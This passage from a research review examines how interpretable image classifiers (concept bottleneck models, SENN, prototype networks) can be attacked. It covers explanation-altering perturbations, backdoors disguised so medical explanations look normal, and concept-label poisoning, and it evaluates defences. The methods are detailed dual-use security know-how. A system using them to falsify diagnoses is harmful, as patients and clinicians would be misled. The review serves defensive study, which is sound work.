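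How much an explanation misleads also depends on who reads it. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that a wrong class with a matching explanation can be more convincing than a wrong class alone. Almost any attack might work on a novice. A reader with some knowledge will check what she can, so the false explanation has to fit the features she recognises. An expert will usually notice a wrong answer, unless the input is ambiguous and the explanation points to something really there. They also describe an attack in which a doctor has already misdiagnosed a patient and the attacker changes the model's correct diagnosis to match hers.

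These are plausible accounts of how people behave, but it takes experiments with people to show how often explanations have this effect.

### The view that the weak point moves

Rasheed and colleagues (2024) reported that CBMs resisted weak and moderate attacks on the class better than ordinary networks. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, found that attackers could alter a CBM's concepts without changing the class. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that these results can both be right despite their apparent contradiction, because the first study counted changed classes and the second counted changed concepts.

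An explanation layer could plausibly both help and harm security. The head responds only to the concept scores, and mostly to the few with large weights, so a change in the background that leaves the scores unchanged can't affect the prediction. But knowing which concepts have large weights also shows an attacker what to target, which is why Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calls the concept layer a new attack surface. An attacker who knows that a skin-cancer model relies on "irregular border" knows which score to lower to make a malignant mole look benign. The attacker still has to change pixels to lower that score, and knowing the concept helps less with that.

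Zhang and colleagues use an image generator to separate two kinds of change to a picture. A geometric change slightly shifts the numbers the generator builds the picture from, so the picture varies smoothly. A semantic change switches named attributes, such as a wing colour, on or off before the generator draws the picture. In their adversarial tests, the CBM withstood geometric attacks better than an ordinary classifier did, but semantic attacks worse. They conclude that concept bottlenecks "shift where and how sensitivity manifests".

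Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether every gain in one place was offset by an equal loss elsewhere, and their results varied with the task. An explanation layer could therefore help one hospital overall and harm another, depending on the attacks each faces. The study tested only generated images, and its CBMs added a concept layer to an already trained network, so models trained on concepts from the start may behave differently.

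### A worked example

Part of the disagreement is about mental arithmetic. A simple model might refer a patient to a surgeon when a score exceeds 2.4. It uses three concepts from a knee x-ray: joint space narrowing (weight 2), bone spurs (weight 2) and calcification (weight 1). For a patient with concept values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

| Concept values | Narrowing | Bone spurs | Calcification | Score | Prediction |
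|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | refer |
| First two swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | refer |
| Each lowered by 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 2.35 | don't refer |

Swapping the first two values reverses the explanation. The surgeon now reads that the patient has severe bone spurs and hardly any narrowing, but the score is the same. Sinha and colleagues warn that a false score for bone spurs could lead to expensive medicine or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

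Lowering every value by 0.03 reverses the prediction. Rounded to one decimal place, the values are still 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, so the surgeon sees the same explanation with the opposite advice.

The swap moves the concept values by a distance of 1.13 without changing the prediction, while the second change moves them by only 0.05 and flips it. The smallest change that would flip it is about 0.033, made in the most damaging direction. As before, this is the lead (0.1) divided by the length of the weight vector (3).

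### Many explanations, one prediction

The swap works because many sets of concept values give the same score, as in the two-concept SENN example. An attacker doesn't even have to keep the score the same, because any score above 2.4 gives the same class.

More classes add constraints but don't remove this freedom. An attacker can preserve the prediction of Koh and colleagues' bird model by keeping the winning species ahead of the other 199. Unless two species are exactly tied for first place, every attribute score can move at least a little without changing the winner. The scores can move further when the lead is larger, so a confident prediction leaves more room for a false explanation. A small lead leaves less room, but it also means a tiny change in the explanation can flip the prediction.

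### The explanation a person sees

The lowered values don't break coupling's guarantee, because the full explanation did change, from 0.90 to 0.87 and so on. Only the displayed explanation stayed the same. A surgeon who knows the weights could compute a score of 2.5 from the displayed values and wonder why the model didn't refer the patient. But she couldn't tell an attack from ordinary rounding, because rounding each value by up to 0.05 can move the score by up to 0.05 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.25. With two decimal places, rounding could hide a change of at most 0.025 in the original score. That is less than the lead of 0.1, so no attack on this patient's x-ray could flip the prediction without changing the display.

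Other displays hide different information. Sinha and colleagues describe CBMs that count a concept as present when its value reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the lowered values produce the same list of concepts as the originals. With a threshold of 0.5, calcification disappears from the list, so this display would happen to reveal the change. In prototype networks, the boxes drawn on an image show where a match is but not how the similarity varies inside the box. Baniecki and Biecek consider the underlying similarity maps more faithful.

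Showing every digit still wouldn't solve the problem. The guarantee is about the difference between the explanations of two inputs, and the surgeon sees only one. If she receives the altered x-ray with values of 0.87, 0.07 and 0.47, she can't tell from her screen that the original would have given 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example starts from concept values, but an attacker usually controls only pixels. The encoder determines whether a small change to the x-ray can produce any of these values. Sridhar gives a lower limit on the size of that change. If the encoder never changes the concept values by more than L times the change in the input, then moving them by a distance d requires an input change of at least d/L. With L = 10, the swap needs an input change of at least 0.113, and lowering each value by 0.03 needs at least 0.0052.

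These are minimums, and an attacker may need a much larger change. If the encoder has learnt to raise narrowing and bone spurs together, perhaps no small change to this x-ray will raise one and lower the other. For a deep network, L may also be so large that the limit rules out almost nothing. The head's weights therefore show which false explanations and flipped predictions are possible in principle, but finding out which ones an attacker can produce with small changes requires testing attacks on a real encoder.

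### Five questions that divide the three views

The three views differ on five questions. No group of researchers has answered all five, so some of the predictions below extend a view's argument to a question its supporters didn't address directly.

| Question | Coupling protects | Coupling gives false security | Coupling moves the weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker change the explanation and keep the prediction? | Rarely, if training keeps explanations stable | Yes, as easily as in any deep network, because the encoder is unprotected | Yes; the concepts can be fragile even when the class is robust |
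| Can an attacker change the prediction without the explanation giving it away? | No, because the full explanation has to change | Yes, because people see only a summary and tend to believe it | Sometimes; the weak point is now the gap between the full and displayed explanations |
| What happens if the model has a path around its explanation? | The guarantee fails, so designers should remove the path | People go on trusting an explanation that no longer determines the prediction | Attacks move to the path that nobody sees |
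| Does the explanation mean what its reader thinks? | Mostly, if people label the concepts or the prototypes come from real images | Often not, because the network and the reader judge similarity differently | It depends on which concepts the designers chose and how the model learnt them |
| Does an explanation layer make the prediction harder to attack? | Yes, because it filters out irrelevant detail | No, because the encoder is as easy to fool as before | Harder for some attacks and easier for others, depending on the task |

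Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have the most at stake in the first question, because they designed SENN to give similar inputs similar explanations. On the second, people who all accept the two-line proof can still disagree about whether a person would notice the change.

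## Can the explanation be changed while the prediction stays the same?

Researchers have changed the explanation without changing the prediction in a SENN, in prototype networks and in CBMs, so tying the two together doesn't by itself protect the explanation. The cause is less clear. The encoder may lack protection, as most deep networks do, in which case developers can add some. Or training the explanation and the prediction together may itself make the concepts easier to change. The experiments mostly suggest that the encoder is the cause, though few groups have run them.

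### Two attacks on handwritten digits

Zheng and colleagues attacked a SENN and the prototype network of Li and colleagues, using code that the models' designers had published. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The SENN had 12 concepts. To attack an image x with class y, the attacker picks a target image xₜ of a different digit and looks for an altered image x* that minimises

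‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λ × classification error of x*.

The first term pulls the concept values towards the target's, and the second keeps the class at y. In the published example, x is a 9 and xₜ is a 2. The altered image still looks like a 9 and the model still classifies it as one, but its concept values are close to those of the 2.

Zheng and colleagues then ran the attack on the whole test set, with 100 random target images. Measured by concept values, an attacked image was generally closer to the nearest target showing a different digit than an unaltered image was to its nearest neighbour showing the same digit. The relevance scores θ hardly changed. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to weight the concepts as it would for an image of a 2, and they did not establish why it happened.

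The attack on the prototype network, which had 15 prototypes, increases the image's average distance from the prototypes of its own digit and decreases its average distance from all the others. It uses no target image and again penalizes changing the class. The predicted label stayed correct in all five published examples.

| Digit shown | Nearest prototype of the same digit, before | Same, after | Nearest prototype of any digit, after |
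|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | a "0", at 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | a "2", at 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | a "0", at 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | a "0", at 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | a "7", at 0.95 |

The network has two prototypes for the digit 2. The image of a 2 was at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from them before the attack, and 1.29 and 1.12 after it. Its distances to all 15 prototypes ranged from 0.23 to 2.34 before the attack and from 0.94 to 1.63 after it, so no prototype stands out any more. Zheng and colleagues write that the nearest prototype of the attacked images was a wrong one, but in their own results the attacked 7 stayed closest to a "7". Across the test set, attacked images were about as far from the prototypes of the right digit as from those of the closest wrong digit.

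The network can classify an image as a 2 even when the nearest prototype is a "0", because its head adds up all 15 distances with learned weights and gives the nearest one no special role. The label still follows from the full explanation, consistent with the two-line proof. But a person who sees the prototypes ranked by distance will assume that the nearest one determined the label.

That assumption can fail without an attacker. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a fish crow that PIP-Net classified as a common raven. The photograph's best match was to a patch of feathers and correctly indicated a crow, but a weaker match to a hooked beak had a larger weight. Some older prototype models avoid this problem with a winner-takes-all rule, which gives an image the class of its nearest prototype. This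 rule can stop an attacker from putting another digit's prototype first while keeping the label, but with the same distances it would have classified the attacked 2 as a 0.

This was a small test that used simple images and allowed large changes to them. A change of 0.3 turns a black background visibly grey, and it is about ten times the 8/255 that Hahnemann and colleagues allowed on colour photographs. The results show that these explanations can be altered a lot, but not how small a change to the image would be enough to alter them.

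### What SENN's stability condition leaves out

The attack on the 9 works by exploiting the fact that SENN's stability condition doesn't limit h. The attack changed the concept values a lot but hardly changed the relevance scores, so by SENN's own ratio the model looks very stable at the image where the attack succeeded.

The condition also applies only within some distance δ of each input, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no minimum for δ. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.3 could easily move the input farther than δ.

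Zheng and colleagues proposed limiting h as well, so that ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ M · ‖x − x₀‖. Substituting this into SENN's condition gives

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · M · ‖x − x₀‖,

so the two conditions together limit the whole explanation. With M = 2 and L = 3, an input change of length 0.1 can move the concept values by at most 0.2 and the relevance scores by at most 0.6. The difficulty is keeping M small, since the encoder also has to give clearly different concept values to a 3 and an 8 that differ by a few strokes.

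People still train SENNs without this second limit. For example, *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same loss as the 2018 paper. The reconstruction error in that loss trains h to produce concepts from which the decoder can rebuild the input, but those concepts can still change a lot when the input changes slightly.

A prototype model without an encoder meets the second condition automatically. If the prototypes are images and the model compares them with the input pixel by pixel, then by the triangle inequality, moving the input by a length r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r, so M = 1. Saralajew and colleagues used this inequality to prove how far an input must move before its class can change. If an encoder comes first, their proof covers only changes to the encoder's output and does not bound how far a change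 in pixels can move that output.

Removing the encoder lowers accuracy. The shallow model that Saralajew and colleagues trained for robustness classified 87.8% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.22% for the network of Li and colleagues. Even M = 1 would do little against the attack by Zheng and colleagues. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves the image a distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Saralajew and colleagues tested a distance of 1, where their proof covered only 15.2% of the test digits.

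### Erasing and adding named concepts

In a CBM the explanation consists of named concepts, so an attacker can choose which concepts a false explanation contains. Sinha and colleagues tried three attacks that keep the predicted class unchanged. Erasure removes a concept from the explanation, introduction adds new ones, and confounding does both.

They used the same bird photographs and knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues, and a set of handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Ten of these concepts identify the digit, and the other two indicate whether it contains straight or curved lines. From each dataset they drew 500 random test images, then skipped those that the model had misclassified or whose concept scores were already poor, so the results apply to images on which the model had been working well.

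The attack makes small changes to the pixels. One term in its objective pushes the concept scores towards the desired values, and another is meant to keep the predicted class the same. On the birds and digits, an erasure succeeds when the concept's score falls below 0.5. The knee concepts are graded, so their values had to change by more than 2. Under joint training, the attacks erased 67% of concepts on the digits, 66% on the birds and 62% on the knees. The same kind of attack without the concept term erased 4%, 1% and 0%. So concepts rarely disappear as a side effect, but an attacker who targets one can usually remove it.

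On the birds, the introduction attack added 33% as many false concepts as the model had originally reported, and 92% of the original concepts remained. On the digits, it added 114%. Every digit contains at least one kind of line, so at most one of the false concepts can be about lines, and the others have to name wrong digits. The explanation for a 4 might then list both 4 and 9, a contradiction that a reader would spot at once. False bird attributes are harder to spot because most combinations of colour and shape are possible.

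Sinha and colleagues scored confounding on the birds and digits by Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts listed both before and after the attack divided by the number listed at either time. The score for the birds was 0.20, so only one in five of the listed attributes appeared both times.

### Joint and sequential training compared

If tighter coupling in training makes explanations easier to move, joint training should leave them more vulnerable than sequential training, in which the class labels never influence the encoder. Both kinds of model compute the class from the concepts alone, so comparing them tests only the effect of the joint loss. Sinha and colleagues concluded that joint training makes concepts more vulnerable. They suggested that jointly trained concepts are more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the class, which an attacker can exploit.

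| Attack and measure | Data | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: concepts removed | digits | 67% | 44% |
| | birds | 66% | 56% |
| | knees | 62% | 54% |
| Introduction: concepts added | digits | 114% | 71% |
| | birds | 33% | 30% |
| Confounding: similarity to the original list (lower means more change) | digits | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | birds | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Confounding: average change in value | knees | 0.57 | 1.06 |

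The joint model did worse in every row except the last. In that row, the attack moved the sequential model's knee concepts almost twice as far as the joint model's, and the concept that moved least shifted by 0.35, compared with 0.13 in the joint model. Sinha and colleagues cite all three sets of results as evidence against joint training and don't discuss this exception. The two knee results may be compatible, since erasure targets one concept at a time and counts only large changes, while confounding moves all the concepts together and takes the average. But on this high-risk dataset, whether joint or sequential training gives the safer explanation depends on the attack.

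Several of the other gaps are small. Each figure is an average over three training runs. On the birds, the erasure rates were 66 ± 7% and 56 ± 4%, and the introduction rates were 33 ± 5% and 30 ± 4%. The gap is wide for both attacks only on the digits.

Encoder accuracy, as well as spurious correlation, may explain why joint training does worse. On the birds, the joint model got 13% of concepts wrong and the sequential model 7%. A less accurate encoder may give less decisive scores, and a score of 0.6 is easier to push below 0.5 than a score of 0.95. This can't fully explain the difference, because on the digits both models got 3% of concepts wrong and the gap in erasure was widest.

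Joint training therefore probably weakens explanations somewhat, at least for birds and digits. It can't be the main cause of the problem, because the attacks still erased about half the concepts in sequentially trained models. A developer who switches to sequential training can expect a modest improvement but will still need to defend the encoder.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

Sinha and colleagues also proposed such a defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), which is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. For each training image, it changes the pixels, within a set limit, to make the predicted concepts as wrong as possible. It then trains the model to predict the correct class and concepts for the original image, and the same concepts for the altered one. The paper's pseudocode instead uses the class error on the altered image, so it is unclear which version they ran.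 Their best results against erasure came from a hybrid schedule that trains only the encoder for the first half of training, then the whole model at a lower learning rate.

| | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts erased, joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts erased, hybrid RCL | 18% | 23% | 1% |
| Class error, joint training | 1% | 19% | 0.38 |
| Class error, sequential training | 2% | 24% | 0.41 |
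| Class error, hybrid RCL | 2% | 28% | 0.45 |

The knee errors are root mean square errors in the predicted grade. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without RCL as similar, which is hard to accept for the birds, where the model misclassified 28% of images instead of 19%. Its error rate was also four percentage points higher than with sequential training. The knee model graded less accurately with RCL too, although its concept scores became slightly more accurate.

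RCL kept much of its advantage when the attacker had a larger budget. On the bird data, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.5 let the attacker erase 99% of the joint model's concepts, but only 36% of the RCL model's. On the knee data, doubling the budget left the RCL model's erasure rate at 1%.

The most impressive figures are open to doubt. The attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so an erasure can fail either because the concept is hard to erase or because the class changed first. A model whose predicted class is easy to change could therefore appear to have a robust explanation, and Sinha and colleagues don't separate the two cases. The knee result is also suspiciously good. Adversarial training sometimes makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker even though damaging images still exist. Testers usually check for this with attacks that don't rely on gradients, and Sinha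 and colleagues report none. Nobody seems to have published an attack designed to defeat RCL since then.

Hoffmann and colleagues got a less dramatic result on ProtoPNet. Their attack makes a prototype match a part of the photograph that the attacker chooses, so the box marking the match could be in the wrong place. They tested the attack on 200 correctly classified bird photographs and counted it as a success if it worked for any of the five most similar prototypes. Adversarial training, in which ProtoPNets were trained on attacked images, cut the success rate by more than half but didn't stop the attack.

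CBMs have an advantage over post-hoc explanations here because they avoid two obstacles to training a network directly for stable heat maps. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe these obstacles in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. The maps are gradients, so training on them requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. And nobody knows the correct map, so the developer would have to preserve the model's own map, including its noise. Tang and Liu's team proposed a method, ATEX, that avoids both obstacles by training the network to keep its prediction constant when the input moves at right angles to the explanation. ATEX was one of the weaker defences in the experiment by Hahnemann and colleagues.

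A CBM has neither obstacle, because its concept scores are ordinary outputs and people have labelled the right answers. This makes its explanation easier to defend, although the design alone doesn't make it robust. SENN and most prototype networks share only part of this advantage, because they have no concept labels to train on.

### Defences since 2024

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) uses six properties, including robustness to perturbations, to compare designs meant to improve on the original CBM. None of the designs has all six.

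*Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lai et al., 2024) is the most direct attempt to stabilise the explanation. It modifies label-free CBMs, which take their concept names from a language model so that nobody has to label the images. On four benchmarks, the modified version was more stable than the alternatives under slight changes to the input and to the set of concepts, with little loss of accuracy.

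*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a CBM that represents concepts in a curved space. Under 15 kinds of image corruption, its list of concepts kept a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 even at the highest of five severities, about 0.35 more than a label-free CBM. However, these corruptions were not designed to damage the explanation. Stability under ordinary damage is weak evidence of security, because models that lost about two thirds of their concepts to a targeted attack lost at most 4% to Sinha and colleagues' attack without the concept term.

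Chen and Zhao accept that an attacker will change the attribute scores, and they try to keep the predicted class correct anyway. They found that an attack on one attribute spreads to others. If a model has learnt to recognise diamond-shaped signs partly by the colour white, an attack on the colour can also change the shape. Training on images with one randomly chosen attribute under attack reduced this spread. But even when the method works as intended, the user gets a correct prediction with a wrong explanation. That may be acceptable in a car that only has to identify the sign, but much less so for a surgeon who reads the concepts to decide what to operate on.

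Sridhar proposed SPECTRA, a training penalty that moves the boundaries between classes further from the training images' concept values. The penalty applies to the head, and Sridhar assumes but does not enforce a limit on the encoder's sensitivity. SPECTRA could make a model more vulnerable to the attack in this section, because if the head's prediction stays the same under larger changes in the concepts, an attacker has more room to create false explanations.

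Sridhar reports the smallest change in concept values that flips the predicted class, in a test with 312 concepts and 15 bird species. With SPECTRA, the reported figure rose from 0.46 to over 4,200. The second number can't be a true minimum, because each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values are further apart than √312, or about 17.7. If the model assigns two birds to different species, the class has to change somewhere between their concept values, and therefore within that distance.

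## Can the prediction be changed without the explanation giving it away?

An attacker who controls a model's training can change its predictions and still leave an explanation that looks normal on screen. Baniecki and Biecek did this with a prototype network for medical images. The full explanation changed, as the two-line proof requires, but someone looking only at the boxes and reference pictures could easily have missed the change. The evidence on CBMs is weaker. Researchers have planted backdoors in them too, but in the main experiments they triggered them by overwriting concept scores inside the model, which an attacker who can only submit a photograph can't do.

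### Backdoors in a medical prototype network

Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Net on two tasks, classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and classifying bone x-rays as normal or abnormal. They tested each task with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-T as encoders. The trigger was one of four small patches placed in any of the four corners of the image, which is harder to train for than a single patch in a fixed place.

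A crude backdoor would show up in the explanation, because one of the prototypes would respond to the trigger patch and PIP-Net would draw a box around it. To avoid this, Baniecki and Biecek fine-tuned a trained PIP-Net on images with and without the trigger, much as Noppel and colleagues had done with ordinary networks. The disguising version of the attack keeps the explanations for both kinds of image close to the originals, while the red herring version does so only for images without the trigger.

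PIP-Net shows evidence for every class, which gives the attacker more to hide. A doctor who reads that a lesion is malignant can also look at the evidence for "benign", and a box there might mark the trigger. Noppel and colleagues' backdoors against post-hoc explanations had to falsify the explanation of only one class, whereas Baniecki and Biecek aligned the explanations of all classes at once.

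| Images | Encoder | Accuracy before and after, disguising | Predictions changed by the trigger, disguising | Accuracy before and after, red herring | Predictions changed by the trigger, red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 86.3%, 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3%, 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin | ResNet-50 | 87.3%, 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0%, 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin | ConvNeXt-T | 87.6%, 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6%, 87.6% | 97.3% |
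| Bones | ResNet-18 | 81.2%, 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2%, 74.8% | 77.9% |
| Bones | ResNet-50 | 82.2%, 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2%, 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Bones | ConvNeXt-T | 82.6%, 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6%, 82.2% | 95.8% |

The accuracy figures are for images without a trigger, and every number is an average over three runs. ConvNeXt-T was the easiest encoder to attack. On skin lesions, the disguising attack lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and changed 91% of predictions. The ResNet-50 bone model's accuracy fell by about five points, but a hospital that downloads a finished model has no clean version to compare it with.

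Baniecki and Biecek also measured how far the prototype scores moved from those of the original network. The extra training changes the encoder for all images, so some movement is unavoidable. Scores for triggered images moved about 1.3 times as far as scores for ordinary images under the disguising attack. Under the red herring attack, they moved about 26 times as far on average, with ratios from about 4.5 (ResNet-18 on bones) to 88 (ConvNeXt-T on bones).

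The success rates include every changed prediction, even when the explanation revealed the trigger. In some of the published examples the prediction didn't change, in others a box marked the trigger, and in some both happened. Baniecki and Biecek write that the attack failed only for a particular corner or patch, but they don't report how often the explanation revealed the trigger. A hospital that received many triggered images would therefore probably notice one eventually. But an attacker who needs only one false diagnosis can test patches and corners beforehand and use a combination that works.

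### How the explanation can change and still look normal

The trigger does not change the head's weights, so it can change the predicted class only by changing the presence scores. But that change can be small. In one published example, the prediction changed mainly because of a single additional prototype, which looked plausible.

Suppose a lesion scores 6.9 for "benign" and 6.6 for "malignant". The trigger raises the presence of one more malignant prototype from 0 to 0.2. If this prototype has a weight of 3, the malignant score rises by 0.6 to 7.2 and the diagnosis flips, with every other number unchanged. The doctor sees the same boxes as before plus one more, or only the same boxes if the prototype's weight is below the display threshold.

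The new box doesn't have to be on the trigger. A deep encoder's output for one part of an image also depends on pixels far outside that part, so a patch in the corner can raise a prototype's score in the middle of the lesion. PIP-Net draws the box wherever the prototype scores highest, even if the pixels that caused the score are somewhere else. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that the backdoor works because no prototype exists for the trigger, so the network matches it to one meant for something else.

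Baniecki and Biecek present their results as evidence against praising interpretable networks over opaque ones where security matters. Their experiments show that PIP-Net's design doesn't prevent a disguised backdoor. But they didn't try the same attack on an ordinary network with post-hoc explanations, so we can't tell from their results whether tying the prediction to its explanation made the attack harder. They also didn't ask any doctors to look for the trigger.

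### Why inspecting the prototypes misses the backdoor

Before using a prototype network, a hospital can review each prototype by looking at the image patches that match it best. Baniecki and Biecek printed the ten closest patches for each of the 70 prototypes used by a backdoored skin-lesion model with the ConvNeXt-T encoder. This review can't reveal the backdoor, because none of the reference images contains the trigger. For example, if a prototype responds to both the dark edge of a mole and the trigger, all ten patches will show dark edges.

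Adding triggered images to the reference set would help, but the reviewer doesn't know what the trigger looks like. If the attacker poisoned the training data and she uses the same data as her reference set, she may find the trigger among the closest patches. Reviewing prototypes is also more useful against accidental shortcuts. Medical images often contain features that accompany a diagnosis by coincidence, and the reference images contain them too.

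PIP-Net can abstain from making a prediction, but a small coloured patch in one corner of an x-ray is unlikely to make it do so. Baniecki and Biecek's skin and bone models never abstained even when given bird photographs, and accepted about 65% of them as familiar. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce the better results that Nauta and colleagues had reported for PIP-Net.

### A backdoor in the concept labels

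In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek expected backdoors to be easier to spot in CBMs and knew of no attempt to plant one. But Lai, Yang and colleagues had reported planting one five months earlier, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (October 2024).

The CAT attack uses a pattern of concept values as its trigger. The attacker can read all the training data and alter a fixed share of it. In each altered record, the attacker overwrites some concept labels and changes the class label to a chosen target, but leaves the photograph unchanged. The model then learns to associate the false concept pattern with the target class.

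Lai and colleagues tested CAT on the bird photographs, with a trigger of 20 of the 116 concepts, and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with a trigger of 17 of the 85. The basic version uses the concepts that matter least to the target class, so that the changes attract less attention. It sets them all to whichever value is rarer in the dataset. An enhanced version, CAT+, instead looks for the concepts and values most strongly associated with the target class.

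| Data | Records altered | Accuracy without the trigger, CAT and CAT+ | Success of CAT | Success of CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (80.7% accuracy before the attack) | 2% | 80.4%, 80.3% | 24% | 78% |
| | 5% | 78.2%, 78.8% | 36% | 88% |
| | 10% | 75.0%, 75.5% | 59% | 93% |
| Animals (84.7% before) | 2% | 83.0%, 82.9% | 31% | 25% |
| | 5% | 80.9%, 80.6% | 50% | 45% |
| | 10% | 76.1%, 77.0% | 65% | 65% |

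Success means that the model assigned the target class to a test image of another class. The table covers one target class per dataset, and its bird species is an easy target. Lai and colleagues also tried 50 target species, altering 10% of the records. The success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95% across these species, averaged about 34%, and exceeded 50% for 18 of them. An attacker who wants the model to predict a particular species may therefore find that the attack hardly works.

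A more basic limitation is that Lai and colleagues set off the backdoor by editing the concept scores directly. They ran each test photograph through the encoder, overwrote the scores for the trigger concepts, and passed the altered list to the head. A real attacker would have to find a photograph that makes the encoder produce all 20 values at once, which Lai and colleagues acknowledge is a new problem for other researchers to solve. The attacks by Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be possible, since small changes to the pixels erased and added many concepts, but producing one exact combination of 20 values is harder. An attacker who could overwrite 20 scores directly would often not need a backdoor, because changing concept scores is supposed to change a CBM's prediction.

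*C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a concept already visible in ordinary photographs, such as water, so that a duck on a lake is classified as a "boat". But it attacks classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and these classifiers don't compute their predictions from a list of concepts.

Counting the training photographs per species would also reveal CAT. The birds dataset has about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species. Altering 2% of them moves about 120 into the target species, which then has five times as many as any other. Even at 1%, where CAT+ still succeeded 58% of the time, the target species would have three times its usual number. The attack would be harder to detect this way in a dataset whose classes already differ greatly in size.

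### Whether people notice the false concepts

CAT can work even when the explanation displays all 116 concept scores without rounding. A reader may or may not pick out the 20 false ones.

Lai and colleagues gave three computer vision experts 60 lists of bird concepts, half of them carrying the trigger, and asked which ones an attacker had altered. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of flagged lists that were altered with the share of altered lists that were flagged. The experts scored 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Three runs of GPT-4 Vision, a model that accepts images as well as text, scored between 0.605 and 0.652. Flagging all 60 lists without reading them would score 0.667, which only one expert exceeded, and only slightly.

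The experts found the task miserable. One complained that there were too many concepts and that many of the unaltered lists were wrong anyway, and compared the attack to "pouring Coca-Cola into Pepsi". The noise in the lists was partly due to Lai and colleagues keeping the original labels for each photograph instead of the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used.

The test doesn't settle whether Baniecki and Biecek were right about labelled concepts. They expected readers to compare the concepts with the image, but the instructions told the experts not to rely on the images or the class labels. The experts also specialised in computer vision, not birds. If a trigger marks a black crow as having white wings and an orange beak, a birdwatcher looking at the photograph should be much better than they were at spotting it. The result is more relevant to an auditor who checks long lists of concept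 labels without looking at the pictures. A radiologist with ten concepts and one x-ray has a much easier task, and an attacker has far fewer concepts in which to hide a trigger.

Lai and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a standard defence that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and flags classes whose trigger is unusual. It wrongly flagged two species and missed the target species. This isn't surprising, because Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern in the pixels and CAT had not added one.

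### ConceptGuard

Within weeks, *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups concepts with similar descriptions, so beak shapes might end up in one group and wing colours in another. It then trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote on the class. If the trigger consists only of wing colours, it can mislead only the model that uses them, and the others can outvote that model.

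ConceptGuard comes with a certificate, a proof that a sufficiently small trigger can't change the result. Each concept belongs to one group, so a trigger of e concepts can corrupt at most e models. A corrupted model can take one vote from the correct class and give it to the target, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if

e ≤ (votes for the winning class − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

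with a small correction for ties. In the main tests, ConceptGuard used four groups for the birds and six for the animals. Even if all the models agree, the certificate covers at most two trigger concepts for the birds and three for the animals. CAT used 20 and 17. Lai and colleagues don't report certified accuracy, meaning the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the certificate covers.

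The proof also treats a group as unaffected if it contains no trigger concepts. But the altered records have false class labels too, and every group's model trains on those labels. When Lai and colleagues attacked the bird data with CAT, each of the four models lost between 4.1 and 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. False labels could therefore change some votes in groups without trigger concepts, which the certificate doesn't account for.

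In practice, ConceptGuard reduced the attacks' success rate by much more than the certificate guarantees. With 5% of the records altered, the success rate on birds fell from 44.7% to 11.6% for CAT and from 89.7% to 17.2% for CAT+. On animals it fell from 48.2% to 13.7% and from 63.8% to 9.2%. Accuracy with no attack rose slightly, from 81.7% to 83.0% on birds and from 90.5% to 91.3% on animals, probably because several models voting together make fewer mistakes than one. The main drawback is that computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

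The results depend heavily on how many groups the defender chooses. With four groups for the animals, CAT succeeded 48.8% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence, although CAT+ fell to 5.4%. With five groups, CAT fell to 10.5% but CAT+ rose to 67.5%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which number is safe, though ten groups worked well against both attacks on this dataset. ConceptGuard also failed against CAT on the birds when the trigger had 23 concepts and the attacker had altered 10% of the records. The attack succeeded 47.0% of the time without the defence and 48.2% with it.

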